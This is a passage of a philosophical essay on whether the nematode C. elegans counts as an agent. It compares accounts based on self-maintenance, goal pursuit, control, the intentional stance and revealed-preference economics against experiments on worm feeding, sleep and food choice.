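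A worm can modulate its coupling with its environment by changing speed. If it crawls at a tenth of a millimetre per second, it will cross a patch of bacteria 2 mm wide in 20 seconds. If it slows to a tenth of that speed, it will have 200 seconds to eat.

The equations don't fully solve the problem. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as one of the changing states, so the asymmetry may depend partly on how the modeller describes the system. A thermostat also seems to satisfy the third equation when it switches on a boiler, so only the other two conditions for agency exclude it.

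### Five cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply their conditions to five cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve its own norm? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the cell benefits | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
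| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium whose metabolism guides it along a chemical gradient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A gas takes its shape from its container, so it fails the first test. In osmosis, water moves through a cell's membrane because of a difference in concentration. This may be good for the cell, but the cell doesn't control the flow. The cell does pass if it pumps ions across the membrane against their natural direction of flow and adjusts the pumping to its needs.

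So a system can keep itself alive without acting. Whether it is an agent also depends on which exchange with the environment is being considered, because Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent relative to a particular coupling. The kitten isn't an agent when it is being warmed, but it could be one when it crawls towards its mother. By the same reasoning, a worm that rain washes out of a compost heap isn't acting, even if it lands on better food.

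### How a worm's neurons maintain its body

*C. elegans* meets the individuality condition in the same way as a cell, but with more parts. An adult hermaphrodite has 959 cells, which it builds and maintains from the bacteria it eats. Its muscles need nutrients from the gut. The gut gets food only because the pharynx, a muscular tube, sucks in bacteria and grinds them up, and the pharynx needs nutrients too. None of these parts would last long without the others.

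To meet the other two conditions, the worm must change how it interacts with the world in ways that help maintain it. Bechtel and Bich (2023), in *Using neurons to maintain autonomy*, show how its neurons do this. A worm on food alternates between roaming, in which it moves fast and rarely reverses, and dwelling, in which it moves slowly, feeds and lays eggs. Each state can last tens of minutes. In a starving worm, neurons called RIC release octopamine, which promotes roaming. Neurons called NSM extend into the pharynx, and when they detect food there, they release serotonin, which slows the worm and makes the pharynx pump. RIC and NSM also inhibit each other, which helps keep the worm from mixing the two states.

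The link to the worm's own norms is clearest when something goes wrong. A worm that takes in noxious food stops pumping, then pumps faster and spits the food out. Worms also sleep after heat, infection or injury. According to research that Bechtel and Bich review, damage to the body triggers this sleep, rather than the mere sensing of harmful conditions. Worms with impaired DNA repair have a stronger drive to sleep. Worms that are short of energy sleep less after stress, perhaps because they put off repairs until they have enough energy.

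A young larva can even rebuild its body to survive a food shortage. When it detects a high concentration of other worms' pheromones, a sign that food may run out, it delays its normal development. If it then gets enough to eat, it grows up as usual; otherwise, it enters a state called dauer, with a thicker skin, larger fat stores and a remodelled pharynx. In this state it hardly moves and can survive for up to four months, whereas an adult normally lives for about 20 days.

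By these conditions, a feeding or sleeping worm is an agent. One part of the case is incomplete, because Bechtel and Bich leave it to later work to connect the motor neurons to the metabolic processes that produce the worm's components. A worm clearly needs to eat to make neurons, but biologists haven't traced the whole cycle in detail.

Reflexes are a harder case. Barandiaran and colleagues want the agent as a whole to be involved in regulating its behaviour, and they leave open whether a helpful reflex that works independently of the rest of the body counts as agency. Few of the worm's reflexes seem that independent. Even its retreat from concentrated sugar depends on how recently it has eaten.

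### Self-production as self-reference

The worm maintains its own parts, which is self-production, one of the four kinds of self-reference. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela named it autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making", in the early 1970s. Theorists use the more general term "closure". Bechtel and Bich explain that in a closed network, one component depends on a second for its production and upkeep, and the second depends on the first, directly or through others.

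Such a network is circular only in the sense that its parts help produce one another. Ribosomes make enzymes, and enzymes help make ribosomes, but neither has thoughts about itself.

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, gave closure a mathematical form. He was concerned with efficient causes, Aristotle's term for whatever does the making, as a carpenter makes a table. Let $f$ be the metabolism that turns food $A$ into products $B$. The enzymes that carry out $f$ wear out, so a process $\Phi$ must use the products to replace them. But $\Phi$ wears out too, and if it needed a replacement process of its own, that process would need another. Rosen avoided the regress by having the products $B$ also supply what replaces $\Phi$, which he called $\beta$:

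$$A \xrightarrow{\;f\;} B \xrightarrow{\;\Phi\;} f \xrightarrow{\;\beta\;} \Phi.$$

The system still needs food from outside. But everything in it that makes something is also something that the system makes.

Rosen argued that no computer program could fully simulate an organism of this kind. Very roughly, each function in the loop is defined in terms of the others, and he thought a program would have to break the loop to get started. Critics reply that loops are common in computing, where a function can call itself and a compiler can compile its own source code. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed a version of Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. If their version is correct, a computer can represent the closure, but Rosen's defenders dispute that it is correct.

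Knowing whether closure is computable would not settle the question of agency. A program might reproduce the whole pattern of a worm's self-production without its simulated enzymes producing any part of the computer, so computability doesn't refute the claim that algorithms can't be agents because they don't make themselves. And if no program could reproduce some feature of closure, we would still need a reason to think that this feature makes a worm's movements its own.

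### The worm or its parts?

Someone could accept all this and still say that the neurons move the worm and the worm itself does nothing more. This worry has a long history. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich and colleagues draw on Jessica Riskin's book *The Restless Clock* to describe a long conflict between people who attributed an organism's activity to a divine engineer and people who attributed it to the mechanics of its parts. Neither side thought the organism itself was active.

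In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and Mitchell (2022) try to restore the organism as a cause of its own behaviour. They identify three threats to this view: that the behaviour is caused entirely by physics at the smallest scale, by some part of the organism, or by the environment. They propose eight criteria that would together rule out all three. An organism can meet each criterion to a different degree.

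Four of these largely restate the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. Thermodynamic autonomy requires a system to keep itself out of equilibrium with its surroundings, behind some boundary, and persistence requires it to last. Together they resemble individuality. Agent-level normativity corresponds to the normativity condition. Endogenous activity means that the system is already active when a stimulus arrives, so the stimulus adjusts what it is doing. This is close to interactional asymmetry, but it fits some worm experiments better, such as the one in which an odour's effect depended on which neurons were already active.

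The others are holistic integration, multiple realisability, historicity and low-level indeterminacy, and they add to the three conditions. Holistic integration is a reply to the claim that one part does everything. Only 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release octopamine, serotonin or either of two related chemical signals, but 251 have receptors for them. Bechtel and Bich find no central controller in the worm. They report that a single neuron, RIS, triggers its sleep, but other neurons activate RIS, and after an injury it responds to a chain of signals from elsewhere in the body.

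A state is multiply realisable if different arrangements of parts can produce it. Roaming may be an example, since researchers looking for one neuron that controls it found several that were active at different times. Knowing that a worm is roaming may be more useful for predicting how far it will travel in the next ten minutes than knowing what any one of those neurons is doing.

Historicity means that a system's past helps to explain what it does now. For example, adult worms that went through dauer as larvae dwell more and roam less than other worms, even on the same food. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency don't require such a past. A cell newly assembled in a lab would be an agent by their definition if it regulated its own upkeep, but it would score very low on historicity.

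The criterion of low-level indeterminacy is harder to justify, because it makes a worm's agency depend on a fact about physics that isn't specific to worms. It requires that events at the smallest physical scale leave open what happens next, so that larger-scale causes can help determine it. Potter and Mitchell consider each criterion necessary. If so, a discovery that physics is deterministic would show that worms had never been agents, even though every experiment on them would have the same results.

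DiFrisco and Gawne, in *Biological agency*, doubt that any experiment could support causation by a whole organism. A researcher can silence a neuron or change a worm's temperature, but can't alter the whole worm while leaving its parts alone, so there would be no way to test whether the whole or the parts had caused a movement. An internal cause isn't enough for agency either. Tidal heating of a moon depends partly on its composition, and we don't conclude that the moon is acting.

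The whole worm can't compete with its parts as an extra cause. But "the worm did it" can also mean that what one part did depended on the condition of the rest, which researchers can test. This is true of the neurons that detect sugar, because their response depends on hunger. If they always responded in the same way, there would be less reason to credit the worm. On this reading, a worm causes its own behaviour to some degree, and that degree may differ from one behaviour to another.

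### Does calling it an agent explain anything?

Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its exchanges with its environment. By their definition, bacteria are agents, and a worm would count as one with or without neurons. The definition also can't explain why one organism behaves differently from another. A fed worm stays inside a ring of sugar and a hungry one crosses it, but both are agents, so the difference must be explained by something else, such as tyramine.

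DiFrisco and Gawne think the same is true throughout biology. Natural selection explains why organisms tend toward food and mates, and mechanisms explain how. It doesn't help to say that a wound heals because the body is an agent with the goal of healing, since nobody could use that statement to predict when healing will fail or to decide which molecule to block in an experiment. Their main target is not accounts that define agency by the way a cell maintains itself. They say only that biologists can explain the processes those accounts describe without the word "agency".

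Ball replies that they have mistaken agency, a phenomenon to be explained, for a rival explanation. Physicists can describe how hydrogen bonds break in ice, but they still talk about melting. He adds that selection can explain why foxes chase hares, but not which way a particular hare will turn, which also depends on the ground, how tired the hare is, and how close the fox has come. A theory of agency would explain in general terms how organisms combine such factors and choose between conflicting goals.

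This answers the objection that agency must be a rival to mechanism, but it doesn't show that the concept is useful. "Melting" is useful because ice, iron and wax have something in common when they melt, which physicists can measure and predict. Ball describes a comparable theory of agency as a goal for biologists. Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, had already proposed measuring how well a system resolves conflicts among its parts, including by giving up short-term gains. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, make the more modest case that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and easier to work with than step-by-step ones, and can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they may leave things out. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*,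 sets a stricter standard, requiring that agency be indispensable to some explanation. Nothing in the account of how worms feed or sleep clearly meets that standard.

Reproduction raises a further difficulty because it can conflict with self-maintenance. DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of *Antechinus*, a small marsupial whose males mate so frantically that they become anaemic and die soon after the breeding season. Males live longer if researchers stop them from mating. The males that mate fail badly if the norm is to keep oneself going, but they may be doing very well if natural selection sets the norm.

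Laying eggs doesn't help to maintain a worm either, and it uses up food. Taken strictly, then, the definition makes a worm an agent when it feeds but not when it lays eggs, which seems an odd place to draw a line. A defender could say that some of the norms come from natural selection, but then they would depend partly on the worm's ancestry and not only on its own organisation.

### Can a habit be an agent?

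Barandiaran and colleagues don't restrict agency to living things. The processes that sustain one another could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, or habits.

Researchers have built simulations that work broadly like the following example. A simple simulated robot has a controller that records what it does in response to each sensor reading. Each time the robot repeats a movement, the record of that movement grows stronger and makes another repetition more likely, while unused records fade. If each repetition adds ten units of strength and a record loses one unit per minute, a habit of circling a lamp will last only if the robot circles at least once every ten minutes on average.

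The circling and the record of it sustain each other, so the habit has some claim to be an individual. It also has something like a norm, since it disappears if the robot performs it too rarely. To satisfy the remaining condition, the habit must change how the robot deals with the lamp in ways that keep the habit going. If the lamp gets brighter, for example, the habit might shift to a wider circle that the robot can keep repeating. Some patterns in these simulations seem to adjust to changes in ways that help them last.

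The agent would then be the habit and not the robot, because the robot's body doesn't depend on the circling. By the same reasoning, a person's nail-biting might be a small agent inside a larger one. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that self-sustaining systems may overlap in the same material. Anyone who finds this absurd could require an agent to make its own physical parts, but would then have to explain why making molecules counts but making a pattern of behaviour doesn't. One answer is that a worm that stops feeding eventually loses the ability to do anything, whereas a robot that loses a habit just does something else. But the worm should be compared with the habit, which stops existing when it fades, as the worm does when it dies.

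## Does an agent have to pursue goals flexibly?

Self-maintenance explains what a worm's feeding is good for, but not how the worm controls it. A worm that came across enough bacteria by chance would maintain itself as well as one that sought them out. The psychologist Michael Tomasello thinks control is what matters for agency. In *The Evolution of Agency* (2022), he proposes that agents pursue goals, make informed decisions about how to pursue them in the present situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. Spinuzzi (2023), in a chapter-by-chapter review titled *Reading :: The Evolution of Agency*, quotes him as saying that agency is about how organisms do things, whatever those things are.

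Tomasello explained his reasoning to the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape*. Natural selection can explain why squirrels everywhere hide nuts for the winter, but it can't have fixed where a particular squirrel should put a particular nut, because every patch of woodland is different. Squirrels instead inherit the ability to look around and decide. Tomasello therefore thinks agency evolves where an animal's surroundings are too unpredictable for built-in responses to work.

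Tomasello models this ability on feedback control. The animal has a goal, perceives its situation, compares the two, and acts if they don't match. An ordinary traffic light lacks this kind of control because it changes on a timer, whether or not any cars are waiting. When Tomasello asked his eleven-year-old daughter how to make traffic lights more intelligent, she suggested adding a camera and a program that turned the light green for the longest queue. He thinks every flexible, intelligent system, living or not, must be organised around this kind of feedback control.

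On this model, an animal responds to a smell because the smell bears on its goal, not simply because the smell triggers movement. Moving then changes what the animal smells next, so cause and effect run in a loop. Tomasello allows exceptions, such as blinking when something flies at your eye. He also denies that the loop needs a little person inside the animal making decisions. Biologists once argued over whether living things contain a special vital substance, but they turned out to be ordinary matter organised in a special way, and he thinks the same is true of agents.

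### From lizards to people

A thermostat is a feedback controller too, so Tomasello needs more than the loop to pick out agents. emptywheel quotes his criterion, which is that an organism acts flexibly toward its goal even in new situations. It can't respond to each perception with one fixed action, and it must be able to act or hold back as events unfold. He then ranks agents by how they make decisions, using living animals as stand-ins for human ancestors:

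| Level | Living example | How it controls its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Animate actor (not an agent) | *C. elegans* | Responds to stimuli |
| Goal-directed agent | Lizard | Decides whether to go ahead with an action |
| Intentional agent | Squirrel | Imagines several actions and chooses between them |
| Rational agent | Chimpanzee | Understands to some degree why things happen, and reflects on its decisions |
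| Socially normative agent | Human | Shares goals with others and keeps to shared standards |

emptywheel's *Goal-Directed Agency and Intentional Agency* illustrates the middle of this ladder. A lizard that spots a cricket steps forward, pauses and charges. If it misses, it turns and gives chase, and if a snake appears, it stops eating and runs. Tomasello describes this as a chain of go or no-go decisions about one action at a time. A squirrel that sees a nut on a lower branch can jump down or go back to the trunk and climb. It looks at the nut, then at the trunk, then at the nut again before it moves. Tomasello infers that it imagines both routes and compares them, using what he calls an executive tier of control. An observer sees only the glances, and emptywheel warns that it is easy to read human planning into them.

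So only animals at the squirrel's level or above have to compare outcomes. A worm that can't do this could still be a goal-directed agent like the lizard. To rule that out, Tomasello needs evidence that the worm can't make even the lizard's kind of decision.

### Is the worm driven by stimuli?

According to emptywheel, Tomasello excludes the worm because it has very few neurons, recognises only a few stimuli, and responds to them mechanically. The number of neurons is a weak reason, since a thermostat has none and Tomasello still says that it has a goal.

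The claim about mechanical responses conflicts with the experiments on hunger and foraging. A worm will cross a ring of sugar that would have held it an hour earlier, and it passes over thin patches of bacteria but later settles on one that is no better. Neither behavior is a fixed response to a perception, and passing over a patch looks rather like a no-go decision. Tomasello could reply that the response is still fixed if the inputs include the worm's hunger and recent meals. But a lizard's charge at a cricket presumably also depends on what it sees and the state it is in, so the same reply would also count against calling the lizard an agent.

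The worm's response to temperature matches his model even more closely. In 1975 Edward Hedgecock and Richard Russell reported that worms on a temperature gradient tend to move toward the temperature at which they grew up with food. A worm raised at 20 °C heads for about 20 °C, more reliably when it is too warm than when it is too cold. After several hours of feeding at another temperature, it heads for that one instead. The worm senses a value, has something that works as a reference value, and moves in a way that reduces the difference. Unlike in a thermostat, the worm's own experience sets the reference value.

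Tomasello could give a better reason for excluding the worm. Spinuzzi reports that Tomasello describes goals as "perceptually imagined situations", and nothing in the foraging experiments suggests that a worm imagines a patch of bacteria before it gets there. But Tomasello seems to rely on this stronger sense of "goal" to exclude the worm after using a weaker one to explain what goals are. In the weaker sense, a goal is only a reference value, like the number on a thermostat's dial, and the worm has at least one. If a goal has to be imagined, the thermostat doesn't have one after all, and we would want evidence that lizards do, beyond the fact that they chase crickets.

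His requirement of flexibility in new situations is harder to apply. A worm can find food on an agar plate, which is unlike anywhere its wild ancestors lived, but it uses cues that they also used, so an inherited rule may be enough. To test for flexibility, an experimenter would have to break the usual connection between cue and food and see whether the worm found another way to get the food.

Tomasello is more cautious about the boundary when speaking to Carroll. He says that in his book he "punts" on when the first goal appeared. He thinks bacteria have no goals and speculates that organisms without nervous systems probably have none. He is confident that vertebrates have goals, but says he doesn't know about insects or octopuses. Neither is on the line of descent that led to humans, which is his subject, so his ladder shows where he is confident that agency exists and doesn't rule it out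 elsewhere. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that he has no reason to begin with reptiles, given how sophisticated some fish and invertebrates are. The objection is unfair about fish, because his lizards stand in for early vertebrates in general, but it holds for invertebrates.

### The wasp and the cricket

Scientists and philosophers have been too quick to call an animal mechanical before. Their favourite example is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which paralyses a cricket and takes it back to a burrow as food for its young. The wasp leaves the cricket at the entrance, inspects the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in the nineteenth century that he had made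 one wasp do this forty times.

Dean Wooldridge retold the story in 1963 as evidence that the wasp's apparently thoughtful behaviour is mindless. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, and Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his book on free will, *Elbow Room* (1984). In *The Sphex Story* (2013), Fred Keijzer went back to the sources and pointed out that Fabre had also tested wasps from another colony, which gave up the routine after two or three repetitions and dragged the cricket straight in. Later observers also found that wasps varied. Writers repeated the popular version for decades without mentioning any of this.

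Even the wasp that inspected its burrow forty times is weaker evidence that wasps lack goals than it seems. A cricket that has moved may be a sign that something is wrong, and checking again takes only a few seconds, whereas a wasp that drags its prey into an occupied burrow could lose far more. The wasps that stopped inspecting don't prove that wasps think, either. Animals often respond less and less to something that keeps happening, and this could have weakened the urge to inspect until the wasps moved on to the next step. To tell whether an animal has a goal, an experimenter needs to know what its behaviour depends on, not just whether it repeats or varies.

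### Does the animal know what its action brings about?

Psychologists who study learning use a stricter test. They call an action goal-directed only if the animal performs it because it knows what the action will produce and wants that outcome. If the outcome loses its value, the animal should stop without having to try the action again and be disappointed.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported the classic version, which used rats, in their 1981 paper *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. Later, with no lever available, the researchers let some rats eat the earned pellets and then injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, to put them off those pellets. They put other rats off the free pellets in the same way. Then they gave the lever back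 but supplied no food. The rats put off the earned pellets pressed less than the rats put off the free ones.

The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this pellet and that this pellet is bad. Illness alone doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing led to something nasty, because pressing produced nothing then.

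We can write the difference between such an action and a habit as an equation. An animal that knows the outcomes of its actions can work out the value of an action $a$ from the probability of each outcome $o$ and the present worth $U$ of that outcome:

$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o).$$

Suppose that half of a rat's presses produce a pellet worth 10, and the rest produce nothing. Pressing is then worth 5. If illness changes the pellet's worth to −4, the value of pressing drops to −2 at once. An animal with only a habit has stored the 5 without the pellet's worth or how often pressing produces one, so it keeps pressing until further presses have lowered the stored value.

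Practice can turn goal-directed action into habit. In 1982 Adams reported that rats which had earned a hundred pellets by pressing a lever pressed less after he devalued the food, whereas rats which had earned five hundred kept pressing. Both groups were the same kind of animal making the same movement, so the test distinguishes between kinds of action rather than between agents and non-agents. We also usually still count habitual behavior as action. A driver who sets out for the shops on a Saturday and turns toward the office out of habit has made a mistake, but has still acted in turning the wheel.

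None of the worm experiments on hunger, food patches or infection meets this standard. Hunger changes whether a worm crosses a ring of sugar, but the smell of food is present throughout and can attract the worm directly. Learning to avoid the smell of harmful bacteria doesn't depend on knowing what a movement leads to. To match the rat experiment, a test on worms would need two movements, each earning a different kind of bacteria, and a final stage with neither the food nor its smell. A worm that no longer wanted one kind would pass by giving up only the movement that had earned it.

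A failure would be harder to interpret. The test depends on an animal's ability to learn arbitrary movements, as rats do when they learn to press a lever. A worm might fail because it lacks that ability or because it has no foresight. Tomasello's lizards might also fail, since turning to chase a cricket that got away isn't evidence that they know what chasing leads to.

### A spider on strings

Some philosophers think an animal can act without any such knowledge. Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that human action is a special case of something much more widespread. He compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving by strings. The legs could move in the same pattern, but only the walking spider makes the movements. We can see this difference without supposing that spiders reflect on anything.

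Frankfurt defines an action as a purposive movement that the creature itself guides. He calls a movement purposive if adjustments would compensate for anything that interfered with its course, even if no adjustment ever occurs. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he still guides the car because he is ready to step in. When the light fades, your pupils widen, which serves a purpose, but this isn't your action because a mechanism in your eye guides the change.

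Biologists can put a worm in the position of the spider on strings by giving chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then flashing a light to make the worm back up. A worm that backs away from concentrated sugar may move in much the same way, but its own senses, hunger and recent past affect whether it does. The second worm fits Frankfurt's description better, as long as the worm itself guides the movement and not just some mechanism inside it, though he doesn't say exactly what distinguishes the two.

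Tyler Burge argues in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) that primitive agency is coordinated behaviour by a whole organism that comes from its central capacities for behaviour, and not purely from one of its subsystems. It doesn't require beliefs or perception in any rich sense. A paramecium, a single cell that swims by coordinating the beating of thousands of tiny hairs, can therefore act. The worm easily qualifies too, since it coordinates its whole body when it crawls toward food.

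Burge's line separates what the whole worm does from what a part of it does, but some behaviours are hard to place. About every fifty seconds, a feeding worm contracts muscles along its body and empties its gut. A rhythm of calcium in the cells of the intestine sets the timing, so this looks like something a part of the worm does. But the contraction involves much of the body, and the worm stops doing it when it leaves food. Coordination across the body is therefore not enough to attribute a behaviour to the whole worm. That depends on whether information from the rest of the animal can change what happens, which is a matter of degree.

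*Mind Everywhere* uses a still broader definition, on which an agent is any system that can promote its goals, whether a cell, an organism, a person or a social group. *Why people are atypical agents* argues that our standard examples of agents should be simple feedback-governed systems such as insects, and that people are agents only by extension, as countries and corporations are. On this view, a worm's lack of deliberation doesn't count against its being an agent. But taking insects as the standard shows that worms are agents only if we have an independent reason to group worms with insects rather than with thermostats.

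### Does an agent have to settle what happens?

Helen Steward requires more of an agent than Frankfurt or Burge do. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), she argues that an agent can move its body, has some form of subjectivity, and is something to which we can properly attribute at least simple states such as wanting or trying. It must also settle some of what its body does, which means determining it at the time of acting, when it could still have gone another way. If earlier events had already fixed that an animal would turn left, the animal settled nothing by turning. Steward concludes that there could be no agents in a deterministic world.

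Steward's conditions explain why we hesitate to call very simple creatures agents. If the workings of its parts fully account for what a creature does, and it has no point of view from which to want anything, the creature itself seems to settle nothing. The variable responses of worms to the same odour don't do much to show that they meet her conditions, because she requires the animal to decide what it does, and no measurement of variability could show that. Because she requires subjectivity, the worm's agency also depends on whether it has experiences, which is at least as hard to find out.

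In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea use dice to argue that determinism doesn't rule out agency. In a deterministic world, the way you throw a pair of dice fixes how they land, but you don't control the result. If you did, you would be an agent with respect to the dice, even if your decision was determined. By control they mean, roughly, that changes in one thing reliably produce changes in another. A worm could have that kind of control over its muscles whether or not the world is deterministic.

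### Agency by degrees

Babcock and McShea use control to argue that agency comes in degrees. They start with goal-directedness, which they recognise by two signs: a thing returns to its path after a disturbance, and it finds that path from different starting points. A dung beetle leaving a dung pile shows both. It carries on over stones, through grass and across an experimenter's hand. It steers by polarised light from the sky, and beetles wearing shields that hid the sky couldn't find their way from the pile.

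The beetle's neurons let it follow the light, but they contain no information about which way to go. Babcock and McShea conclude that a larger, external structure, which they call a field, always guides a goal-directed thing. Even a rock falling down a well counts as slightly goal-directed, since gravity guides it to the bottom.

The rock is hardly an agent, however, because it controls no part of itself. Agency requires fields inside the system that guide smaller parts of it. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current is dragging one out to sea. Only the other swimmer is directing the movement. That swimmer wants to get away from noisy children, and the want, a large pattern of brain activity, directs smaller centres that control the muscles.

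A system tends to have more agency the more levels of guidance it contains and the more of them work side by side. A bacterium has a few levels, a beetle has many, and a human has many more. *C. elegans* would presumably fall between the bacterium and the beetle. Its sensory neurons influence other neurons, which influence motor neurons and muscles, and it has partly separate systems for feeding, avoiding harm and finding a comfortable temperature. In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) describes the steps on his ladder as qualitatively distinct architectures. Babcock and McShea hold that agency does not begin at any particular step.

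Babcock and McShea accept two consequences that many people will find odd. One is that a hurricane has some agency, because its rotating winds direct the formation of the eye and the wall of cloud around it. The other is that an external field reduces the agency of whatever it guides. A bacterium swimming aimlessly has more agency than one swimming toward food, and a beetle that can't see the sky has more than one that can. By the same reasoning, a worm wandering over a bare plate is more of an agent than a worm following a smell to food. They think organisms do best with a moderate amount of agency, giving some of it up to the environment in return for guidance.

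It is also unclear how to count levels, since the worm's motor neurons and muscles could be treated as one level or two. Babcock and McShea acknowledge that many levels make a high degree of agency likely but do not guarantee it. Their definition of control suggests a more direct measurement. In Gordus and colleagues' experiment, a pulse of odour had less control over the worm's neurons when AIB, RIM and AVA were all active than when only AIB was, and the state of the worm's own network had more control. An experimenter could measure that difference for one behaviour at a time. But a worm that ignored the smell of food for no good reason would then score higher than one that followed it. Babcock and McShea could accept this result, but Tomasello could not, because he wants decisions to be informed.

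## Is agency in the system or in the observer's description?

On the accounts so far, a worm's self-maintenance, goals and levels of control are properties of the worm, whether or not anyone is observing it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett started from the observer instead, arguing that having beliefs and desires just means being a system whose behavior others can reliably predict by treating it as if it had them.

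Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, you work out a chess computer's next move from its circuits and voltages. From the design stance, you assume that an object works as its designers intended, as when you expect an alarm clock to ring at the time you set. From the intentional stance, you treat the chess computer as a rational agent that knows the position and wants to win, and you expect it to make a good move. You could in principle predict every move from the physical stance, but nobody could do the calculation in time.

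The intentional stance helps predict some of the worm's behavior. Someone who knows nothing about neurons could guess that a hungry worm is more likely than a fed one to cross a ring of sugar toward the smell of food. The same person would expect a worm to stay on the only patch of bacteria in an arena, but worms repeatedly left it. We could explain this by attributing to the worm a false belief that there is better food elsewhere, but if we can always add a belief after the fact, we aren't predicting anything.

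In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett denied that beliefs and desires are only a convenient fiction. His example was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. A five-cell shape called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. An observer could predict the whole grid by applying the rule to each cell, but one who has noticed gliders can predict much of it far more quickly. Dennett counts such a pattern as real because this shortcut works, whether or not an observer chooses to use it.

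He also accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behavior, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact that settles which is right. So it matters how we measure the success of an intentional description, and economists have a precise test for one kind of intentional description.

### Worms on a budget

A consumer maximises utility if a single ranking of the options explains all their choices as the best they could afford. Economists can check this from purchases alone, using the generalised axiom of revealed preference.

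Suppose two shoppers each spend $8 a day on fruit. On Monday apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and on Tuesday the prices are reversed.

| Shopper | Monday's basket | Tuesday's basket | Cost of Tuesday's basket on Monday | Cost of Monday's basket on Tuesday | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 apples, 1 orange | 1 apple, 6 oranges | $13 | $13 | Pass |
| Ben | 2 apples, 3 oranges | 3 apples, 2 oranges | $7 | $7 | Violation |

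On each day, Ben could have bought the other day's basket and had a dollar left for more fruit. If more fruit is better, his Monday choice implies that he prefers Monday's basket, and his Tuesday choice implies that he prefers Tuesday's. No ranking can place each basket above the other. Ann couldn't afford the other day's basket on either day, so her choices don't conflict.

In general, let $x_i$ be the basket that someone buys at prices $p_i$. Buying $x_i$ reveals a preference for it over $x_j$ if $x_j$ cost no more at the time:

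$$p_i \cdot x_i \ge p_i \cdot x_j.$$

Such preferences can form a chain, from $x_i$ to a third basket and from there to $x_j$. The axiom requires that whenever a chain leads from $x_i$ to $x_j$, the buyer of $x_j$ could not have bought $x_i$ for less:

$$p_j \cdot x_j \le p_j \cdot x_i.$$

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied this test to worms in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*. A worm swallows bacteria by contracting its pharynx, and the researchers treated each contraction, or "pump", as a unit of spending. They held one worm at a time by suction where two streams of liquid met. One stream carried *Comamonas*, on which worms grow fast, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, a food of medium quality. The worm's head swung between the streams while electrodes recorded its pumps for 12 minutes. Doubling the density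 of a food halved its price in pumps, because each pump then brought in twice as many bacteria.

The researchers tested seven combinations of densities on untrained worms and on worms that had spent about a day on a plate with patches of both foods. At equal densities, both groups spent more than half of their pumps on the better food, and the trained worms favored it more strongly. When the better food was very dilute, both groups spent most of their pumps on the other one. Neither group's average choices contained any violations.

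This result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers gave each worm only one combination so that it wouldn't fill up and change its preferences, which meant no individual worm could make inconsistent choices. The seven combinations were also a lenient test, which a simulated worm choosing at random would pass 87% of the time. Katzen and colleagues therefore considered a stricter set of eleven, which a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time. From curves fitted to the original data, they estimated that worms would pass it at least 98% of the time, but they did not test worms on it.

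Katzen and colleagues also proved that an animal will always pass if the share of its pumps that goes to a food never falls when that food becomes relatively cheaper. Ben's purchases show why, since he bought fewer apples on the day they were cheap. A worm would therefore pass even if it ignored the food and swung its head evenly between the streams, because half of its pumps would go to each food at every price. An economist could describe this worm as maximising the product of the two amounts it eats. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence that a worm values anything. The effects of price and training are better evidence, because they show that the worm responds to what is in the streams.

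### What does "as if" license?

Katzen and colleagues claim only that worms choose *as if* they were maximising utility, and they point out that consistent choices need not involve reasoning. An as-if claim can predict what someone will do without describing how they do it. The economist Milton Friedman defended this kind of claim in 1953 with the example of an expert billiards player, who shoots as if he had solved the equations for the paths of the balls. The equations can predict his shots even if he has never seen them.

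In the worm experiment, the utility description doesn't predict the choices any better than a simple response curve. The researchers fitted the share of pumps spent on the better food, $f_H$, with

$$f_H = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(r-r_0)/k}},$$

where $r$ is the logarithm of the other food's price divided by the better food's price. The worm divides its pumps equally at $r_0$, and $k$ sets how gradually its preference changes. They also fitted a utility function that economists often use for human consumers:

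$$U = \left(\beta q_H^{\rho} + (1-\beta) q_M^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

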